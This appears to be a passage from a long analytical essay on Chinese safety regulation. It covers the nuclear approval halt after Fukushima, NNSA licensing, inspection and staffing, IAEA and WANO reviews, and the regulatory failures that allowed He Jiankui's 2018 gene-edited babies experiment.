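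China Daily also reported that some research reactors and fuel facilities fell short on earthquake resistance, that some operators had no procedures for a severe accident, and that operators in general were weak at assessing tsunamis. The inspectors were confident that a tsunami like Japan's would not happen on the Chinese coast, because the sea there is shallow, island chains shield it, and the major tectonic collision zones lie further out. They considered typhoon surges a much greater danger. Their one significant worry was the Manila Trench, where an earthquake could send waves to Guangdong, and they admitted that Chinese research on tsunamis was weak. The geology supports their conclusion, but it is odd to rule out such a tsunami so flatly while admitting that the research is weak.

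Yang Fuqiang, a consultant to the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, doubted the overall verdict. He told Cui that such a long and complex audit was unlikely to have found such simple problems. He worried more about people than equipment, because China was building more reactors than any other country but had fewer experienced nuclear engineers than many.

In this case, at least, the State Council did more than endorse what its regulator had written. In February 2012 it considered the inspection report and the draft safety plan, and approved neither. Zhou (2012), in *China responds to Fukushima*, calls this surprising, because ministries normally settle their disagreements before a proposal reaches the State Council. The Council asked for further investigation and changes, and approved both documents on 31 May.

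### The improvements and the safety plan

*China moves to strengthen nuclear safety standards*, by Li, Portner and Xu, lists three deadlines for operators. By the end of 2012 they had to waterproof every opening through which a flood could reach important equipment, and obtain mobile generators and pumps to cool the fuel in a blackout. By the end of 2013 they had to strengthen flood defences, reassess the risks from earthquakes and tsunamis, guard against hydrogen explosions, and write plans for emergencies at several reactors at once. By 2015 they had to calculate how likely natural disasters were to cause an accident.

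Some of these requirements were specific. A mobile power supply had to run at full power for at least four hours on the fuel it carried, and for at least 72 hours with refuelling. It had to be kept in a building that could survive a stronger earthquake than the plant itself was designed for, so that a collapse would not disable it. The government's safety plan put the cost of improving the 41 reactors at about 80 billion yuan by 2015.

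The NNSA published the plan in June 2012 and invited the public to comment, a step that the World Nuclear Association calls unprecedented for Chinese nuclear regulation. The plan limits serious core damage in a new reactor to less than once in 100,000 years of operation, and large releases of radiation to less than once in a million. A fleet of 100 reactors at the limit would average one damaged core every thousand years. Engineers estimate these frequencies with models of what could go wrong, so the estimates are only as reliable as the models' lists of faults.

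The numerical limits alone would hardly have ruled out the CPR-1000, because its designers already claimed almost exactly the same figures for it. Under a separate, stricter clause, reactors built from 2016 onwards should practically eliminate the possibility of a large release of radiation. Zhou expected this to push companies towards newer designs.

### How the halt ended

The industry did not restart as soon as the safety plan was approved, although the State Council's original decision had seemed to promise that it would. The planners had still not produced new development targets. One unnamed expert told Cui that construction would probably wait "for the sake of stability". The public was nervous, and the party was about to change its leadership.

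In October 2012, about nineteen months after the suspension, the State Council approved the remaining plans and lifted the halt on three conditions:

- New reactors had to meet Generation III safety standards.
- No company could build an inland plant before the end of 2015.
- The industry was to expand at a "reasonable pace", with 58 GW in operation by 2020 and another 30 GW under construction.

The first two conditions were real restrictions. The pace was slower only than the industry had hoped, because 58 GW was still well above the 40 GW in the official 2007 plan. The State Council had never formally adopted the larger expansion that it cut back.

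The first four projects to go ahead included two of the units that the government had suspended in March 2011. The design condition was also open to interpretation. Steve Kidd, an industry consultant writing in NS Energy, thought that an upgraded version of the CPR-1000 would "arguably" qualify. India Environment Portal's *China warned over 'insane' plans for new nuclear power plants* reports that a Chinese scientist later said officials had discussed raising standards again and decided against it because of the expense. Outsiders cannot easily check that claim, but it fits the usual incentives.

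### Which conditions still hold in 2026

The requirement for newer designs has lasted. On 31 July 2026 the State Council approved eight reactors, all Chinese Generation III models. World Nuclear News' *China approves construction of eight more reactors* (2026) lists six Hualong Ones and two Guohe Ones, which are enlarged reactors derived from an American design. The requirement was easy to keep because it suited the industry. China's three main nuclear companies had all announced their own Generation III designs by 2012, and a rule favouring such designs helped them replace foreign technology and gave them something to export.

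The restriction on inland plants has lasted past its deadline. The five-year plan for 2016 to 2020 called for "active preparatory work" on inland plants, but approvals have continued to go to the coast. The 11 reactors approved in 2024 went to four coastal provinces and the coastal region of Guangxi, as Alice Li reported in the South China Morning Post. The ten reactors in World Nuclear News' *Ten new reactors approved in China* (April 2025) are all on the coast, and Caixin's *Beijing Clears Eight New Reactors as China Accelerates Nuclear Buildout* (2026) places the latest eight in coastal provinces too.

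The official reason for this restriction was earthquake risk, which Kidd considered little more than an excuse for slowing down. The World Nuclear Association instead cites worries about polluting rivers and drawing too much water from them during droughts. Neighbours can also object to inland plants. Early in 2012 the government of Wangjiang county filed an official complaint about the Pengze plant, which a company was preparing to build across the river. Four days after the State Council approved the safety plan, investors put 400 million yuan into Pengze, and in October they learned that it would have to wait. The restriction may not last. CSIS's *China’s Nuclear Energy Priorities Under Its 15th Five-Year Plan* notes that land on the crowded coast is growing scarce, and that reactors which need no cooling water could eventually make inland sites more practical.

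China no longer approves reactors at that slower pace. World Nuclear News' *China approves 11 new reactors* lists six approvals in 2019, four in 2020, five in 2021 and ten in each of the next two years. The State Council approved 11 more in 2024, ten in 2025 and eight by the end of July 2026, bringing the total since the start of 2022 to 49. That is nearly twice the number under construction when it halted approvals after Fukushima. China now has 120 reactors in operation, under construction or approved, according to ABC Color's *China aprueba ocho nuevos reactores nucleares por 23.700 millones de dólares* (2026).

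The government wants 110 GW of nuclear capacity by 2030, up from about 62 GW at the end of 2025. It may well fall short, since it missed its targets of 58 GW for 2020 and 70 GW for 2025. Investor.bg's *Китай одобри разширяване на ядрените си мощности за 25 млрд. долара*, which relays a Bloomberg report, attributes the misses to the freeze after Fukushima and to supply problems after the pandemic. So the halt was a lasting setback, even though the government never intended it to shrink the programme for good.

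### The railway crash as a warning about reactors

The Wenzhou train collision, which happened while the halt was in force, gave critics of the nuclear programme a domestic example. Six days after the crash, Tu and Livingston (2011) argued in *Wenzhou Crash Shows the Dangers of China's Nuclear Power Ambitions* that high-speed rail and nuclear power had grown in the same risky way. In both industries, China bought advanced technology from several foreign companies in exchange for market access, adapted it in a hurry, and spread it across the country faster than it could train people to run it. A German expert had wanted two to three months of training for the first drivers of 350 km/h trains, but the drivers' superiors cut it to ten days.

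Tu and Livingston thought that nuclear power had the same weaknesses. China had already built a Canadian design and was now building French, Russian and American ones, and each type needs its own spare parts, procedures and trained staff. They also doubted that newer reactors would solve the problem. The trains at Wenzhou had automatic protection that should have made a collision impossible, and nobody had yet operated some of the new reactor designs for long enough to find their faults. They expected a major nuclear accident unless the government gave up its most aggressive targets, and thought the consequences might destabilise the political system.

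No such accident has happened. The World Nuclear Association reports no Chinese event above level 2 on the international scale, where Fukushima was rated 7, the maximum. But this record is weak evidence against the warning. If China had an average of 40 reactors over the fifteen years since 2011, it has accumulated about 600 reactor-years. Even if its reactors were ten times more dangerous than the safety plan allows, the chance of a damaged core in that time would be about 6 per cent.

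The comparison is weakest on regulation. The nuclear companies needed licences from the NNSA, which, unlike the railway ministry, did not run the industry it regulated. The NNSA had too few staff, but it was still better than having no outside regulator.

### Precaution or another reaction

The case for calling the halt a precaution is fairly strong. Officials believed that Chinese reactors were newer than Fukushima's and that the coast was safer, and they could have told the public so. Instead, they suspended approvals within days and kept the suspension in place for a year and a half, at the expense of state-owned companies. Zhou told the 2011 conference that no other country had halted new approvals, although some governments had by then gone further and shut reactors down. The halt also led to stricter requirements for new designs and emergency equipment at old plants.

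However, the timing suggests that the leaders needed a shock to act. They had heard the regulator's warning in 2009, and in January 2011 their own research office had recommended much of what they adopted in October 2012. The evidence about Chinese plants barely changed between January and March 2011, but by then a technically advanced country had lost control of several reactors on live television, and some Chinese people were buying up salt because they believed it would protect them from radiation.

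Domestic events also contributed to the length of the halt. Zhou observed that the train crash, other accidents and unrest had made Chinese attitudes to public safety more cautious. If so, part of the extra delay was a reaction to a domestic scandal in another industry. Kidd adds that central planners welcomed the chance to reassert control over provinces competing for nuclear projects, a motive that had little to do with safety.

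The halt is probably best understood as a precaution, but there is little sign that the leadership would have taken it without Fukushima. It applied almost entirely to reactors whose construction had not started. Work continued on the 26 reactors already under construction, whose quality had worried Li Ganjie in 2009, though inspectors examined them more closely than before.

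## How China regulates nuclear plants in ordinary times

The State Council rarely halts the whole nuclear programme. In ordinary years, reactor safety depends on licences and inspections. Among the older cases, these are the best candidate for advance restraint, because China set up its nuclear regulator, the NNSA, in 1984 and issued regulations on civilian nuclear installations in 1986, before its first nuclear power plant started in 1991. The Chernobyl disaster may have hastened the regulations, which came out six months later, but the regulator already existed and China had no nuclear power plants in operation.

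The main statute is the *Nuclear Safety Law of the People's Republic of China*, which the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress passed in September 2017 and which took effect in January 2018. It covers power reactors, research reactors, fuel factories and waste sites. Separate rules cover military facilities.

### One reactor, from site to demolition

A state-owned company that wants to build a reactor needs the State Council's approval and a series of permissions from the NNSA. Roughly speaking, the State Council decides whether the country should have the reactor, and the NNSA decides whether it is safe enough to build and run.

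| Stage | What the company submits | What the NNSA can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Siting | A safety analysis covering geology, earthquakes, water and population | Its written opinion accepting the site |
| Construction | A preliminary safety analysis, an environmental assessment and quality assurance documents | The construction licence |
| First fuel | A final safety analysis, quality assurance documents and an emergency plan | The operating licence |
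| Operation | Periodic safety assessments, and a request for each important change | Changes to major equipment, operating limits or approved procedures, and any extension of the reactor's life |
| Decommissioning | A new safety analysis and environmental assessment | The licence to dismantle the plant |

These are approvals in the full sense, because the company has to wait for an answer before each step.

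Refusing a reactor is cheapest at the siting stage, when the company has spent little. The last entirely safe time to stop is just before the first fuel is loaded, because until then the plant contains no nuclear reaction and can't melt down. But by that point the company has spent billions of yuan, and if the regulator refuses the operating licence, the company is left with an idle plant. Refusal achieves much less at the end of a reactor's life. The NNSA can reject a bad plan for dismantling the plant, but somebody still has to look after the radioactive building in the meantime.

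The NNSA assigns the technical review of each application to a support organisation, which must have no conflict of interest with the applicant. For construction and operating licences, the NNSA also consults other ministries and the provincial government, which have three months to reply. Once the technical review is complete, the NNSA must grant the licence within 20 days if the plant meets the requirements. The law sets no deadline for the review itself, so reviewers who doubt a design can keep asking questions without formally refusing the application.

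A construction licence lasts for up to ten years, after which the company needs a new review to continue building. Delays caused by national policy are an exception if an evaluation finds no safety risk. A company would therefore not automatically lose its licence because of another halt like the one after Fukushima.

The controls also apply to suppliers. A Chinese firm that designs, makes, installs or tests nuclear safety equipment needs its own licence, and its welders and testers need personal qualifications. Foreign suppliers only have to register, though the NNSA inspects the equipment they send. If a nuclear supplier worked as carelessly as the makers of the Wenzhou signalling equipment, both it and the plant that bought its equipment would have to satisfy an outside regulator.

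An operating licence lasts for the reactor's design lifetime, which can be several decades. The NNSA can tighten the licence's terms as standards rise. To run the reactor for longer, the operator must apply five years before the licence expires and show that the plant still meets the standards. Operators must also reassess their plants periodically, to catch problems that the original licence could not have prevented. One such problem arose at Qinshan, where the State Council's 2011 inspection found that land reclamation had made the dike too low.

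### Stop orders and fines

The NNSA sends inspectors to plants that are being built, operated or dismantled. They may enter the site, read the records, question staff and demand corrections on the spot. If an operator refuses to correct one of the more serious violations, the NNSA can order it to stop construction or suspend operations. The 1986 regulations also allow the NNSA to stop activities that endanger safety.

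The stop order matters far more than the fines. An operator that runs a reactor without a licence faces a fine of 1 million to 5 million yuan. A 1 GW reactor produces about 24 million kilowatt-hours a day. At 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour, that earns nearly 10 million yuan, so the maximum fine is about half a day's revenue. An operator that fails to provide *defence in depth*, the layers of independent protection on which the whole safety case rests, gets a warning and an order to correct the fault. Even in serious cases, the fine is at most 1 million yuan.

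When a state-owned company pays a fine, the money only moves from one part of the state to another. Its managers have more to fear from personal consequences. The law allows fines of up to 200,000 yuan on the individuals responsible for unlicensed operation, and a safety scandal can end a career in a state company. But stopping a reactor costs a large state-owned company 10 million yuan a day, so the official who orders it needs both the expertise to be sure of the fault and the standing to insist.

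### Enough inspectors

The best public evidence about the NNSA's expertise comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-system body that sets nuclear safety standards. It sends teams of foreign regulators to review the regulator of any country that invites them. A team visited China in July 2010 and made 39 recommendations and 40 suggestions. Another visited in 2016 to check how China had followed up on them.

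The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Report to China* (2016) describes a much larger regulator than the one of 2010.

| | 2010 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff in the nuclear safety departments at headquarters | 59 | 85 |
| Staff in the regional offices | 100 | 331 |
| Staff of the Nuclear and Radiation Safety Centre, the NNSA's technical arm | 162 | 600 |
| Budget for nuclear and radiation safety regulation, in yuan | 11 million | 45 million |
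| Reactors in operation | 10 | 32 |

The NNSA's staff tripled from 321 to 1,016, but so did the number of operating reactors, leaving about 32 staff per operating reactor in both years. Staffing per reactor improved only if reactors under construction are also counted, as they should be, because they need a great deal of inspection. With those included, and with reactor numbers from early 2011 as the starting point, staffing rose from about 8 to 18 people per reactor. The budget figure is harder to interpret because it comes to roughly 44,000 yuan per employee, which seems too little to include salaries.

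Most of the new staff went to the technical centre, which made the NNSA less dependent on outside experts, some of whom might also work for the industry. Recruitment had also become easier. In 2010 low pay had made it hard to attract engineers. Since then, civil servants' salaries had risen and some salaries at the state nuclear companies had fallen, and a vacancy at the NNSA could now draw hundreds of applicants.

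The 2016 team judged that China had dealt with 62 of the 79 findings, and closed another nine because it trusted China to finish the work. Eight remained open, including one on the Nuclear Safety Law, which the legislature had not yet passed, and one on the lack of a long-term strategy for radioactive waste. The team asked, for example, who would monitor a waste repository after it closed or its operator ceased to exist.

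The reviewers also found confusion over which agency protects workers from radiation. The NNSA told them that its coordination with the health authorities had improved. But when they visited an irradiation facility, they learned that the work safety administration had recently taken over some duties that overlapped with the NNSA's, and that the two agencies were not coordinating their supervision. Each agency could therefore assume that the other was checking, as the dispatcher and the station operator could at Wenzhou. The team left the findings on this issue open.

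Such a review has limits as evidence. The government invited the team, the NNSA supplied a self-assessment as a starting point, and the reviewers spent under two weeks in the country, mostly talking to the regulator's own managers and staff. They visited one nuclear power plant and one irradiation company. In their report, they warn against using the number of findings to measure a regulator's quality. But they didn't simply accept what the NNSA told them about radiation protection, and the staffing figures are specific enough to be useful.

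By July 2025, when the IAEA completed a full review, China had 59 reactors in operation, 32 under construction and 21 planned. The review team's leader, a former head of the British nuclear regulator, called the NNSA strong, competent and trusted, according to the IAEA (2025). But the team discussed a staff shortage with the NNSA, and the team leader said the regulator would need to recruit and train a significant number of people. In 2016 the NNSA had 1,016 staff, or about 18 for each reactor in operation or under construction. With the same number of staff in 2025, it would have had about 11.

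Two of the team's recommendations are surprisingly basic. It asked the NNSA to document how it draws up inspection plans and set up a comprehensive programme for overseeing *safety culture*, meaning the habits and attitudes that lead staff to report a fault rather than hide it. Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, had earlier reported concern about safety culture in Chinese plants and noted that management errors contributed to every major nuclear accident. A regulator can inspect physical structures such as walls much more easily than it can measure whether a junior engineer would contradict his manager, and China's inspections after Fukushima had concentrated on physical structures.

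### Independent from whom

Unlike the railways in 2011, nuclear power has separate bodies for operation, promotion and regulation. State-owned companies build and run the reactors, the National Energy Administration and the China Atomic Energy Authority promote the industry, and the NNSA, which is part of the environment ministry, regulates it.

That ministry is a better home for a regulator than an energy ministry would be, but it isn't quite neutral on nuclear power. It is responsible for clean air, and the IAEA's reviewers heard in 2016 that the government wanted nuclear power to replace fossil fuels partly to reduce air pollution. A vice-minister of the environment heads the NNSA, which gives it some standing, but the heads of the biggest state companies tend to have similar rank. The party controls appointments at both the regulator and the companies.

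In 2016 the IAEA asked China to write the NNSA's independence into law and separate it from bodies with interests "that could unduly influence its decision-making". The law that followed a year later does this only in part. Article 4 lists "independent regulation" among several principles, and Article 6 makes the NNSA responsible for regulating nuclear safety. No article protects its budget, gives its head a fixed term or forbids other ministries from pressing it for a decision. The bodies that carry out technical reviews must be free of conflicts of interest, but the law sets no similar requirement for the ministers above them.

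In practice the NNSA has probably had more independence than the text guarantees. Li Ganjie warned publicly in 2009 that the nuclear programme was growing too fast, and he still headed the NNSA when the IAEA team visited seven years later, so he evidently didn't lose his job over the warning. But it is hard to name a power reactor that the NNSA has refused outright. That might be because companies abandon or repair weak projects before a formal decision, or because the NNSA is reluctant to block projects the leadership wants, and outsiders would struggle to tell which.

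The NNSA faces its hardest test when it has doubts about granting a construction licence for a reactor that the State Council has already approved. Refusing would block a decision by the cabinet it answers to. The law allows the NNSA to refuse, but its officials would be more likely to ask for changes and take longer over the review.

In addition to the Nuclear Safety Law, China now has an Atomic Energy Law, which the legislature adopted on 12 September 2025 and which took effect on 15 January 2026. The law had been on the legislature's plans, on and off, since the 1990s. Its 62 articles are meant both to promote atomic energy and to ensure its safe use, according to China Daily's *New law strengthens China's atomic energy oversight* (2025). NPC Observer's *Atomic Energy Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025) identifies the industry ministry and the China Atomic Energy Authority as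 the main drafters, so the bodies that promote atomic energy largely wrote the law.

In 2016 the IAEA advised China to keep all safety matters in the Nuclear Safety Law and to make sure that the Atomic Energy Law didn't restrict the NNSA's powers. China apparently didn't follow the first part. According to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026), the Atomic Energy Law also requires defence in depth and makes operators primarily responsible for safety. The Nuclear Safety Law already did both. This duplication does no harm as long as the two laws agree, but a company that wants to contest an NNSA order can now look for grounds in a second law.

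### Over 700 reactor-years

Countries report nuclear mishaps on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which runs from 1 to 7, with 0 for events with no safety significance. Each level is meant to be about ten times as serious as the one below. Level 1 is an anomaly. Level 2 is an incident, such as a significant failure of safety equipment without actual consequences, or a worker's exposure to more than the annual radiation limit. Level 3 is a serious incident, which at a power plant can mean a near accident with no protection left. Levels 4 to 7 are accidents, and only Chernobyl and Fukushima have been rated level 7.

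By the end of 2020, China's power reactors had run for 407 *reactor-years* (one reactor running for one year) without an event above level 2. If an average of about 55 reactors have run since then, the total had passed 700 by October 2026. The World Nuclear Association still reports no event above level 2.

The government presents this record as proof that its system works. Its white paper on nuclear safety, republished by the USC US-China Institute, claims that China regulates by the strictest standards and has always had a good safety record. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said something similar to a party newspaper in Global Times' *China's development model has alleviated concerns about nuclear safety*. He is better informed than most people, but part of his agency's job is to promote nuclear power, and he was unlikely to criticize a host country in an interview with its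 state media.

China's 700 reactor-years without an event above level 2 are enough to rule out a very dangerous programme, but not much more. When something has never happened in *n* years of operation, a standard rule of thumb puts the highest plausible rate at about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. For China, that is about one event above level 2 every 230 reactor-years, or one about every four years with 59 reactors. The true rate is very likely much lower, but the record alone can't show whether China meets its target for new reactors of less than one damaged core in 100,000 reactor-years.

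Each country also rates its own events, and a plant has to report a mishap before anybody can rate it. Officials would find it nearly impossible to hide a meltdown, because foreign instruments would detect the radiation. They could much more easily hide a level 2 event or rate a level 3 event as a 2. The reported absence of disasters is therefore more reliable than the reported absence of serious incidents.

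### Inspections by other operators

Ding and Li (2026) attribute the good record largely to the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). Nuclear companies founded it in 1989, after Chernobyl, and its members inspect and grade one another confidentially.

In a WANO review, experienced staff from other companies' plants spend a few weeks at the host plant. They watch operators at work, follow maintenance jobs, read records of past mishaps, and compare what they see with WANO's performance objectives. They then tell the plant's managers what is wrong, and other reviewers come later to check whether the managers have fixed it. WANO keeps updating its standards with good practices its reviewers find and lessons from events at other plants.

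This might work because an engineer who has run a control room knows where people cut corners, and an operator can be frank with a visitor whose report won't appear in a newspaper or lead to a fine. The companies also share one another's risks to an unusual degree. After Fukushima, Chinese companies received no new approvals for a year and a half, so each has a strong interest in the others' competence.

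Ding and Li count 29 WANO review activities in China from 2016 to 2018, but only three IAEA missions. That is about ten WANO reviews a year, when China had somewhat more than 30 reactors in operation. Ding and Li also draw on cases from individual plants, including an improvement plan at Qinshan and an episode over a control panel at Ningde.

It is weaker evidence that WANO made the plants safe. A plant can host many reviews without improving much. A case from a single plant can show that managers took WANO seriously, but not how the fleet would have done without it. The comparison also leaves out the NNSA, whose inspectors visit the plants routinely and, unlike WANO, can order them to stop.

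IAEA missions to plants do a similar job to WANO's, but usually in public. In June 2025, an IAEA team finished a 17-day review of the San'ao plant before it began commercial operation, and the IAEA (2025) announced that the operator was committed to safety. Such an announcement reassures the public, but a plant manager probably learns more from a blunt, confidential list of faults.

Other explanations for the record are at least as plausible. Most Chinese reactors are young, and many share a few designs, so lessons from one plant apply directly to others. The emergency generators and flood defences that the government required after Fukushima must have helped a little. A programme of average quality would probably also have gone 700 reactor-years without a disaster. WANO may well deserve some of the credit, but the public evidence doesn't show how much.

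If Ding and Li are right about WANO, the nuclear case is weaker evidence for advance restraint by the party-state. WANO's recommendations are not binding, so the companies would have restrained themselves, with help from foreign colleagues, while the government allowed the inspectors in. Licensing is still advance restraint, because the NNSA can refuse a licence, but it would explain less of the result.

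### What the public can find out

WANO's secrecy makes its reviews franker but prevents outsiders from checking them. Safety rankings that might have allowed some comparison between plants were no longer public after 2012. Outsiders therefore rely mostly on what the operators and the NNSA choose or are required to publish.

On paper, the Nuclear Safety Law requires the NNSA to disclose its licensing decisions, inspection reports, radiation levels and any accidents. Operators must publish annual safety reports and the radioactivity of what they discharge, and anyone may ask the NNSA for information. The law exempts state secrets and trade secrets but defines neither, and these exemptions could cover a lot in an industry with military origins and state-owned companies.

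The law treats operators that withhold information more leniently than people who spread false information. An operator that fails to publish required information is first ordered to publish it, and is fined 100,000 to 500,000 yuan only if it refuses. Police can punish anyone who fabricates or spreads false information about nuclear safety. The threat of punishment might stop a panic like the run on salt in 2011, but it could also silence an accurate early warning, because nobody outside the plant can prove that a report is true in the first hours of an accident.

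The law gives everyone the right to report hazards and violations to the NNSA. But the article granting this right doesn't promise anonymity, or protection for workers who report their own employer, so an insider at a state company would have to trust the regulator a great deal to report a problem.

Ordinary people also have a say in where plants go. Operators and provincial governments must consult those affected on major safety questions, for example by questionnaire or public hearing, and then tell them the outcome, but neither has to accept their objections. An operator that skips the consultation gets a warning or, in serious cases, a fine of up to 1 million yuan.

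When the NNSA considers a construction or operating licence, it has to consult only the province where the plant will stand, although radiation and river water cross provincial borders. This consultation would have done little for Wangjiang, a county in Anhui Province whose government complained in 2012 about the Pengze plant across the river in Jiangxi. The State Council's ban on inland plants did far more to protect the county.

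### More reactors, the same regulator

Several criticisms of the system concern the growth of the nuclear programme. In *China's Response to Nuclear Safety Post-Fukushima*, Lam, Cheung and colleagues (2018) were unsure whether China's oversight of nuclear safety could prevent a catastrophic accident in such an ambitious programme. A regulator that can adequately oversee 30 reactors can be overstretched by 60, even if its staff remain just as careful.

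Corruption could make this worse. In 2010 a Beijing court sentenced Kang Rixin, the former head of China National Nuclear Corporation, one of the main reactor companies, to life in prison for taking bribes. A manager who takes bribes for contracts is less likely to reject a supplier's work, which leaves the NNSA's inspectors as the main defence against bad equipment rather than the second, though equipment bought this way isn't necessarily bad. A faster building programme creates more opportunities for bribery and leaves less time to examine each contract.

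The NNSA has turned partly to software to make up for its staff shortage. The 2025 review praised its use of AI tools for making decisions and overseeing plants, and the team leader called its technology an example to other regulators. Such tools can go through documents much faster than people. They are less likely to detect a tired welder or an operator who has stopped believing an alarm, so they relieve the shortage of reviewers at headquarters more than the shortage of inspectors on site.

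The shortage will also last longer than the building boom. The second reactor at Zhangzhou, in Fujian Province, began commercial operation on January 1, 2026 (Xinhua, 2026). Reactors of this type have a design life of 60 years, so the NNSA may still be inspecting it in 2085.

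## The gene-edited babies of 2018

Regulators know where every nuclear plant is, but they may never find out that someone has edited a human embryo, which takes only a small laboratory and the help of a fertility clinic. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had changed when they were embryos. China's health ministry had forbidden this in 2003. Yet Issues in Science and Technology's *Lessons From the He Jiankui Incident*, an essay by three Chinese bioethicists, describes government regulators as just as shocked as everyone else, and they apparently learned of the experiment from He himself.

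### Editing an embryo

CRISPR-Cas9, or CRISPR, is a tool for changing DNA at a chosen place. A guide molecule leads a protein called Cas9 to a matching stretch of DNA, and Cas9 cuts it. The cell often makes errors when it repairs the cut, and these can disable the gene.

He Jiankui wanted to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter some immune cells. Most strains of HIV can't infect people who inherit two broken copies of the gene, and He Jiankui said he wanted to give babies similar protection. *Getting serious about the challenge of regulating germline gene therapy* quotes his public account, in which his team put the father's sperm into the mother's egg and immediately added "a little bit of protein and instructions for a gene surgery". The team grew the embryos in a dish before placing them in the mother's womb.

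An edit this early can reach every cell in the body, including those that later make eggs or sperm. Scientists call this *germline* editing, and the children may pass the change on to their own children. A mistake in editing an adult patient's blood cells, by contrast, harms only that patient.

CRISPR was not accurate enough to edit embryos intended for pregnancy. It sometimes cuts DNA in the wrong place, and Peng, Lv and colleagues (2022) note in *Responsible governance of human germline genome editing in China* that early Chinese experiments on embryos that could not have become babies produced a surprising number of these *off-target* changes. An edited embryo can also be a *mosaic*, in which some cells carry the change and others don't. A laboratory can remove only a few cells for testing without destroying the embryo, so a good result doesn't prove that the untested cells are sound.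 Even a perfect edit might have made the twins more vulnerable to other infections.

The edit's likely benefit was small. The fathers had HIV but the mothers did not, and specialists pointed out at once that existing techniques, such as separating sperm from the fluid that carries the virus, already stop a father from passing it on. The edit could therefore help only if the children encountered HIV later in life, when they could protect themselves in the same ways as anyone else. The three bioethicists add that if the twins never catch HIV, nobody will know whether the editing is the reason.

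Scientists at an international summit in 2015 agreed that it would be "irresponsible" to use germline editing in patients until researchers had resolved the safety problems and society broadly accepted it. *Lessons Learned From Failures and Success Stories of HIV Breakthroughs* lists this agreement among the standards that He Jiankui broke.

### Eight couples

The main official account of the experiment comes from investigators for Guangdong, the province that contains Shenzhen. According to Xinhua's *Guangdong releases preliminary investigation result of gene-edited babies* (2019), He Jiankui started the project in June 2016 and put together a team that included some overseas members. From March 2017 to November 2018, he experimented with eight volunteer couples. One couple dropped out, five did not conceive, and two women became pregnant, one of whom gave birth to the twins He Jiankui called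 Lulu and Nana.

The other woman was still pregnant when the investigators announced their findings in January 2019. The court that tried He Jiankui in December 2019 counted three babies. *Human genome editing* gives August 2019 as the expected date of the third birth but could not confirm it.

The couples did not have a fully free choice. He Jiankui offered them fertility treatment, care and daily allowances worth about $40,000, and his team did not explain the technical terms or tell them about other ways to prevent HIV. Chinese rules also bar clinics from giving in vitro fertilisation (IVF) to couples if either partner has a sexually transmitted disease. For a man with HIV who wanted children, an illegal experiment may have looked like the only way to get treatment in China. To get round the ban, He Jiankui had other people take the volunteers' blood tests.

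### What the rules already said

The clearest prohibition is in the health ministry's norms on assisted reproduction, *人类辅助生殖技术规范* (2003). One line forbids staff to manipulate the genes of human eggs, sperm or embryos for the purpose of reproduction. The norms contain no penalties, but the ministry's earlier measures, *人类辅助生殖技术管理办法* (2001), do, and they required clinics to follow the norms.

Two other documents applied, at least in part. The first was the science and health ministries' joint principles for research on embryonic stem cells, *人胚胎干细胞研究伦理指导原则* (2003). The second was the health authorities' measures on ethics review, *涉及人的生物医学研究伦理审查办法* (2016), which came into force in December 2016, three months before He Jiankui's experiments on the couples began.

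| Rule | What it prohibited | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Measures on assisted reproduction, 2001 | Fertility treatment outside an approved institution, or against the ministry's norms | For clinics, a warning, a fine of up to 30,000 yuan and discipline for staff; prosecution if the act was also a crime |
| Norms on assisted reproduction, 2003 | Gene editing of eggs, sperm or embryos for reproduction; IVF where a partner has a sexually transmitted disease | None of their own |
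| Principles for embryonic stem cell research, 2003 | Growing research embryos for more than 14 days, or implanting them in a person or animal | None |
| Ethics review measures, 2016 | Medical research on people at an institution without an ethics committee | Possibly too weak, according to Peng and colleagues |

The maximum fine was 30,000 yuan (about $4,300), roughly a tenth of the value of the package He Jiankui offered to parents. It was also aimed at clinics, but he was a university professor. The stem cell principles applied even less clearly to his work, because he was trying to produce babies rather than stem cells. Only the national legislature can create a crime, so the ministries could not have threatened him with prison on their own authority.

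He Jiankui broke an explicit ban that was fifteen years old. Peng and colleagues write that China had no law or regulation directly addressing germline editing before 2018, but this is true only of laws and State Council regulations. China had no serious punishment for breaking the ban, and Li (2026), in *The Criminal Law Regulatory Logic and Future Pathways of Gene Editing Technology*, likewise finds no clear criminal liability in the rules of that period.

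This weakness may have been partly deliberate. The Hastings Center's *From Gene-Edited Embryos to Covid* cites a Chinese law professor who observed that research institutions often prefer to leave punishments out of official guidelines to avoid hindering researchers.

### The checks that failed

An ethics committee should have been the first obstacle, but He Jiankui showed volunteers a certificate of ethical approval that investigators found to be fake. Forging one was easier because Chinese researchers needed approval only from a committee at their own institution or hospital, so nobody outside had a record to check it against. If a national authority had also had to approve the experiment, he would have had to fool the authority itself.

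*Analysis of ethics dumping and proposed solutions* gives a slightly different account, in which a hospital approved the research without an effective review. The hospital named on the certificate denied having approved anything. The public evidence doesn't fully settle which account is correct, but no committee properly examined the plan in either version.

Public registration came too late to help. Researchers are supposed to enter a clinical trial in a public registry before they recruit anyone, so that outsiders can see what they plan to do. He Jiankui's trial appeared in the Chinese registry on 8 November 2018, about twenty months after his experiments began and only weeks before he announced the births. The registry recorded trials but did not approve them, so earlier registration could have warned other people but could not have blocked the trial.

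The hospital staff are harder to excuse, because IVF is difficult to do in secret. Under the 2003 norms, an IVF centre must employ at least twelve specialists, including six doctors, three laboratory staff and three nurses. It must also check each couple's identity cards and marriage certificate, and hold a health ministry permit that officials re-examine every two years. The blood tests should have excluded all eight couples, but evidently nobody checked that the blood came from the right men.

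He Jiankui had help from insiders. His colleagues Zhang Renli and Qin Jinzhou were embryologists, specialists in handling eggs and embryos, who worked at medical institutions in Guangdong. A clinic's checks are designed mainly to catch unsuitable patients and are much less effective against a staff member who knows the procedures and wants to get round them.

He Jiankui's employer, the Southern University of Science and Technology, said it had known nothing of the experiment and that he had been on unpaid leave since February 2018. But the experiments had already been running for eleven months when his leave began. To find out about them, the university would have had to ask about his work outside his official projects, and nobody there seems to have been responsible for doing that.

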